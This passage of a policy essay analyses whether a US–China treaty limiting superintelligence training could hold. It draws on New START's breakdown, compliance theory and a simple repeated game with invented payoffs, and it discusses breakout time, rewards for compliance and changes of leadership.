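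New START broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but said Russia would keep to the numerical limits. The United States then stopped sharing its own data. The State Department later reported that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024, but not by enough to matter militarily. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the main limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments had no formal agreement when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

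In New START's last years, Russia apparently stayed close to the treaty's limits without inspectors, even while the United States was arming Ukraine. This is encouraging for an AI agreement, but Russia could do so because a few hundred extra warheads would have gained it nothing. Inspections were also the first part of the treaty to stop when relations worsened, and an AI limit could not last long without them.

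### Do states need to be punished?

Political scientists disagree about why countries keep treaties like New START. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that most states keep most of their agreements, and that the threat of punishment has little to do with it. Governments negotiate treaties that suit them. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it out of habit and some sense of obligation, and because recalculating the national interest before every decision would be tiresome. When states do break the rules, it is usually because the rules are vague, the government cannot control what happens on its own territory, or compliance takes time. They recommended clarifying the rules, sharing information and helping struggling states instead of relying on sanctions, which are expensive and which governments rarely agree on.

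In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance with treaties was high, but thought this was because most treaties require states to do little that they would not have done anyway. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement usually gives each state more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so it needs a stronger punishment to hold. States know this and tend not to sign deep agreements they cannot enforce, which makes the record of compliance look better than it would if they did.

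New START partly supports Downs and colleagues. When the treaty came into force, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already under the limit of 1,550. The United States declared 1,800 and had to make cuts, though not painful ones. The treaty still kept Russia from building back up and let each side see what the other had. But we can't tell from it whether either country would have given up a weapon it expected to win with.

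An AI limit would produce many of the problems that Chayes and Chayes describe. A company might miscount the computation in a training run, or two governments might disagree about whether a new technique counts as training. Sanctions would be a foolish response to these problems. An open violation is different, because the government understands the rule, can follow it, and has decided not to. The work of Downs and colleagues is more useful for such cases. The Krasnoyarsk radar was also a clear violation, and Moscow gave it up only after the United States withheld something Moscow wanted.

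Each side could punish the other for breaking a US–China agreement, without an outside enforcer. Under the nuclear treaties, the punishment was that the other side would stop complying too. Whether that is enough to deter violations of an agreement on superintelligence depends on how much a government expects to gain by breaking the agreement first.

### A repeated game

Suppose two countries decide every year whether to keep a limit on AI. If both keep it, each gets a benefit of 3 that year. If one breaks it, that country gets 5 that year, but the other then abandons the limit too, and both get 1 a year from then on. Each country values a benefit received next year at 0.9 of the same benefit this year, the year after at 0.81, and so on. These numbers are invented to make the argument easier to follow.

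A country that always keeps the limit gets 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. A country that breaks it gets 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 14. Both countries should therefore keep the limit, even though the only punishment for breaking it is that the other country breaks it too. New START follows roughly the same logic.

Superintelligence changes the game because a violator might win it. Let *q* be the chance that breaking the limit gives a country a superintelligence it can control, and suppose this is worth 10 a year forever. If the project succeeds, the country gets 5 + 90 = 95. If it fails, the country gets 14 as before. On average, breaking the limit is worth

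14 + 81*q*.

This is more than 30 once *q* is above 16/81, or about 20 per cent. A government that thought it had a one-in-four chance of winning would therefore break the limit. The threat that its rival would follow would not stop it, because the rival's response would no longer matter after a victory.

Now suppose that nobody can control a superintelligence, and that building one brings the violator −10 a year instead. Success then gives it 5 − 90 = −85, and breaking the limit is worth

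14 − 99*q*.

This is never more than 14, so breaking the limit is never worthwhile. The better the government's scientists are, the less it wants them to try. It would keep the limit even if it had no rival.

Most governments would be somewhere in between: they might think that superintelligence would probably make them dominant but could also go very wrong. The table shows how worried a government must be for the limit to hold. In the last column, disaster is ten times worse, at −100 a year, because it seems odd to assume that human extinction would be only as bad as world dominance is good.

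| Chance of building superintelligence after breaking the limit | Breaking it pays if the chance of losing control is below | The same, if disaster is ten times worse |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 15% | 3% |
| 50% | 27% | 5% |
| 100% | 36% | 7% |

So consent depends mostly on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is. If both think a superintelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of escaping control, keeping the limit is the better choice for them in every row of the table. If one thinks the chance is 2 per cent and that it could probably build a superintelligence, it will want to leave, and the limit will not last, however worried the other government is.

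At the moment, a limit that China would happily keep might not be attractive enough for the United States. According to ABC News, Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins." That view is close to the version of the game in which success is worth 10 a year. The United States also has far more chips than China, so its chance of success would be higher.

These beliefs could also change after the two countries signed. Safety researchers would presumably keep working under a limit, and if they made progress, governments would become less afraid. In the third row of the table, a government that lowered its estimate of losing control from 40 to 20 per cent would switch from keeping the limit to breaking it. This would be a bad reason for a treaty to collapse, since the research might be wrong, or right only about existing systems. The agreement should therefore set out how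 the two countries would decide together that a larger run was safe, so that a government that thought it had solved the problem could use that procedure instead of openly breaking the limit.

### When the other side is too frightened to retaliate

The game assumes that when one country breaks the limit, the other does too. This is believable for nuclear missiles, since a few more American missiles would not have made Americans much less safe. But a country afraid of superintelligence would hesitate to respond in kind.

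If the violator expected its rival to keep complying, it could expect to get 5 every year instead of once, for a total of 50, compared with 30 for keeping the limit. Breaking the limit would then be the better choice even for a country with no hope of reaching superintelligence, because it could train somewhat better models than anyone else was allowed to have. A government that fears superintelligence more will be better at keeping its own promise but less able to hold its rival to the same promise.

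A frightened government would need some other response, such as stopping trade or technical cooperation, or perhaps restarting only the less dangerous kinds of training. The response would only need to cut the violator's benefit from 5 a year to a little under 3, as long as the violator did not expect to win outright.

### Lowering the temptation

A longer breakout time would help the bargain hold. In the calculation above, a successful violator starts to benefit from its victory a year after breaking the limit. If it had to wait five years, it would need about a 30 per cent chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. With a ten-year wait it would need 51 per cent, and with a 17-year wait the attempt would not be worthwhile even if success were certain. A long wait would also give the rival time to react, which should lower the chance of success.

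MIRI considered scrapping AI chips and the factories that make them, which could extend the wait to ten years or more. But the United States, which has most of the chips, would bear most of the loss, and better algorithms would gradually shorten the wait.

The two countries could also make compliance more rewarding. If keeping the limit were worth 4 a year instead of 3, a country would need a 32 per cent chance of success to gain by violating it. With a five-year wait as well, it would need 49 per cent. The extra benefit might come from lower tariffs or shared access to AI systems that both countries had judged safe. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised help with nuclear power to countries that gave up the bomb.

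The benefits of a bargain should arrive in instalments. North Korea received its fuel oil under the Agreed Framework in yearly shipments, so it always risked losing the next one if it broke the deal. A single large shipment at the start would have removed that incentive to comply.

Mazarr's proposal for mutual promises not to attack AI projects, combined with stronger defences at home, would make limits harder to enforce by force. But it could make voluntary compliance more likely, because a country that was well defended against cyberattacks and new weapons would lose less if its rival got superintelligence, and the rival would gain less. If victory were worth 6 a year instead of 10, a violator would need a 36 per cent chance of success to gain from breaking the agreement, up from 20 per cent. Secure nuclear weapons help in the same way, if Fearon is right that AI will not be able to disarm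 them.

Mazarr's promise would also reduce the fear of being attacked while complying. A government that expects its rival to strike may want a better AI for protection, even if it does not want to dominate anyone. But a government could easily make this promise without meaning it. The promise would be more convincing if the two countries also took steps that are hard to fake, such as letting each other's experts test their most capable models.

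Reassuring China would not be enough to keep the United States in an agreement because, as Pimpale noted, the leading country has little reason to sign a treaty that helps only the weaker one. The agreement would also have to offer Washington something, or Washington would have to be frightened. Root's model of the race, in which only shared dangers made cooperation plausible, points to the same conclusion as the simple game here.

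The new US–China dialogue has more potential than its vague wording suggests. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models. If American and Chinese scientists ran the same tests and saw the same alarming behaviour, their governments would have less room to disagree about the danger. Reassuring results, however, might lead both governments to relax. Each government would also suspect the other of exaggerating the risk to slow it down, so the scientists would need to repeat each other's experiments rather than just read the results.

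### When the leaders change

Trump's term ends in January 2029. Xi has no term limit, but he is 73. An agreement to hold back superintelligence for decades would have to survive several leaders in each country, some of whom would have campaigned against it or owed their position to people who disliked it.

American presidents have often dropped their predecessors' agreements. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020 and again in 2026. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. A country that keeps to its side of an agreement can do nothing to prevent this kind of withdrawal.

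The possibility of a new leader weakens an agreement even before the leadership changes. Suppose that in the repeated game there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the other country's next leader will abandon the limit, after which both countries get 1 a year. Keeping the limit is then worth about 20.5 instead of 30, because the limit may not last. Violating it would be worthwhile with only an 8 per cent chance of winning, down from 20 per cent. Each government might break a limit it liked because it did not trust the other country's voters or Politburo to choose a leader who would keep it.

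But some agreements have survived much greater upheavals. The Soviet Union signed START in July 1991 and ceased to exist in December. Its weapons were now in four countries, and all four agreed the next May to take over its obligations. The treaty came into force in 1994. New START lasted through three American presidents, though it was within two days of expiring when Joe Biden extended it in February 2021. In both cases the new governments, even if they disliked their predecessors, still wanted roughly what the old ones had wanted, including to avoid an expensive, uncontrolled arms race.

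Congress can make it harder for a president to leave an agreement. A December 2023 law bars the president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law could protect an AI agreement, though a president might ignore it and the courts might not intervene. Ratifying the agreement as a treaty would also require two-thirds of the Senate. That is very difficult to get, but it would show Beijing that both parties supported the deal. China has no equivalent check, because its legislature would approve whatever Xi signed and would presumably also approve if his successor cancelled it.

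Physical changes are harder to reverse than legal ones. A new president can cancel a promise almost immediately, but if the previous government had dismantled its largest data centres, rebuilding them would take years. By then the rival country would have noticed, and voters might have chosen someone else. The two countries would have to make these physical changes early, while the leaders who wanted the agreement were still in office, and in stages, so that neither gave up its chips long before the other.
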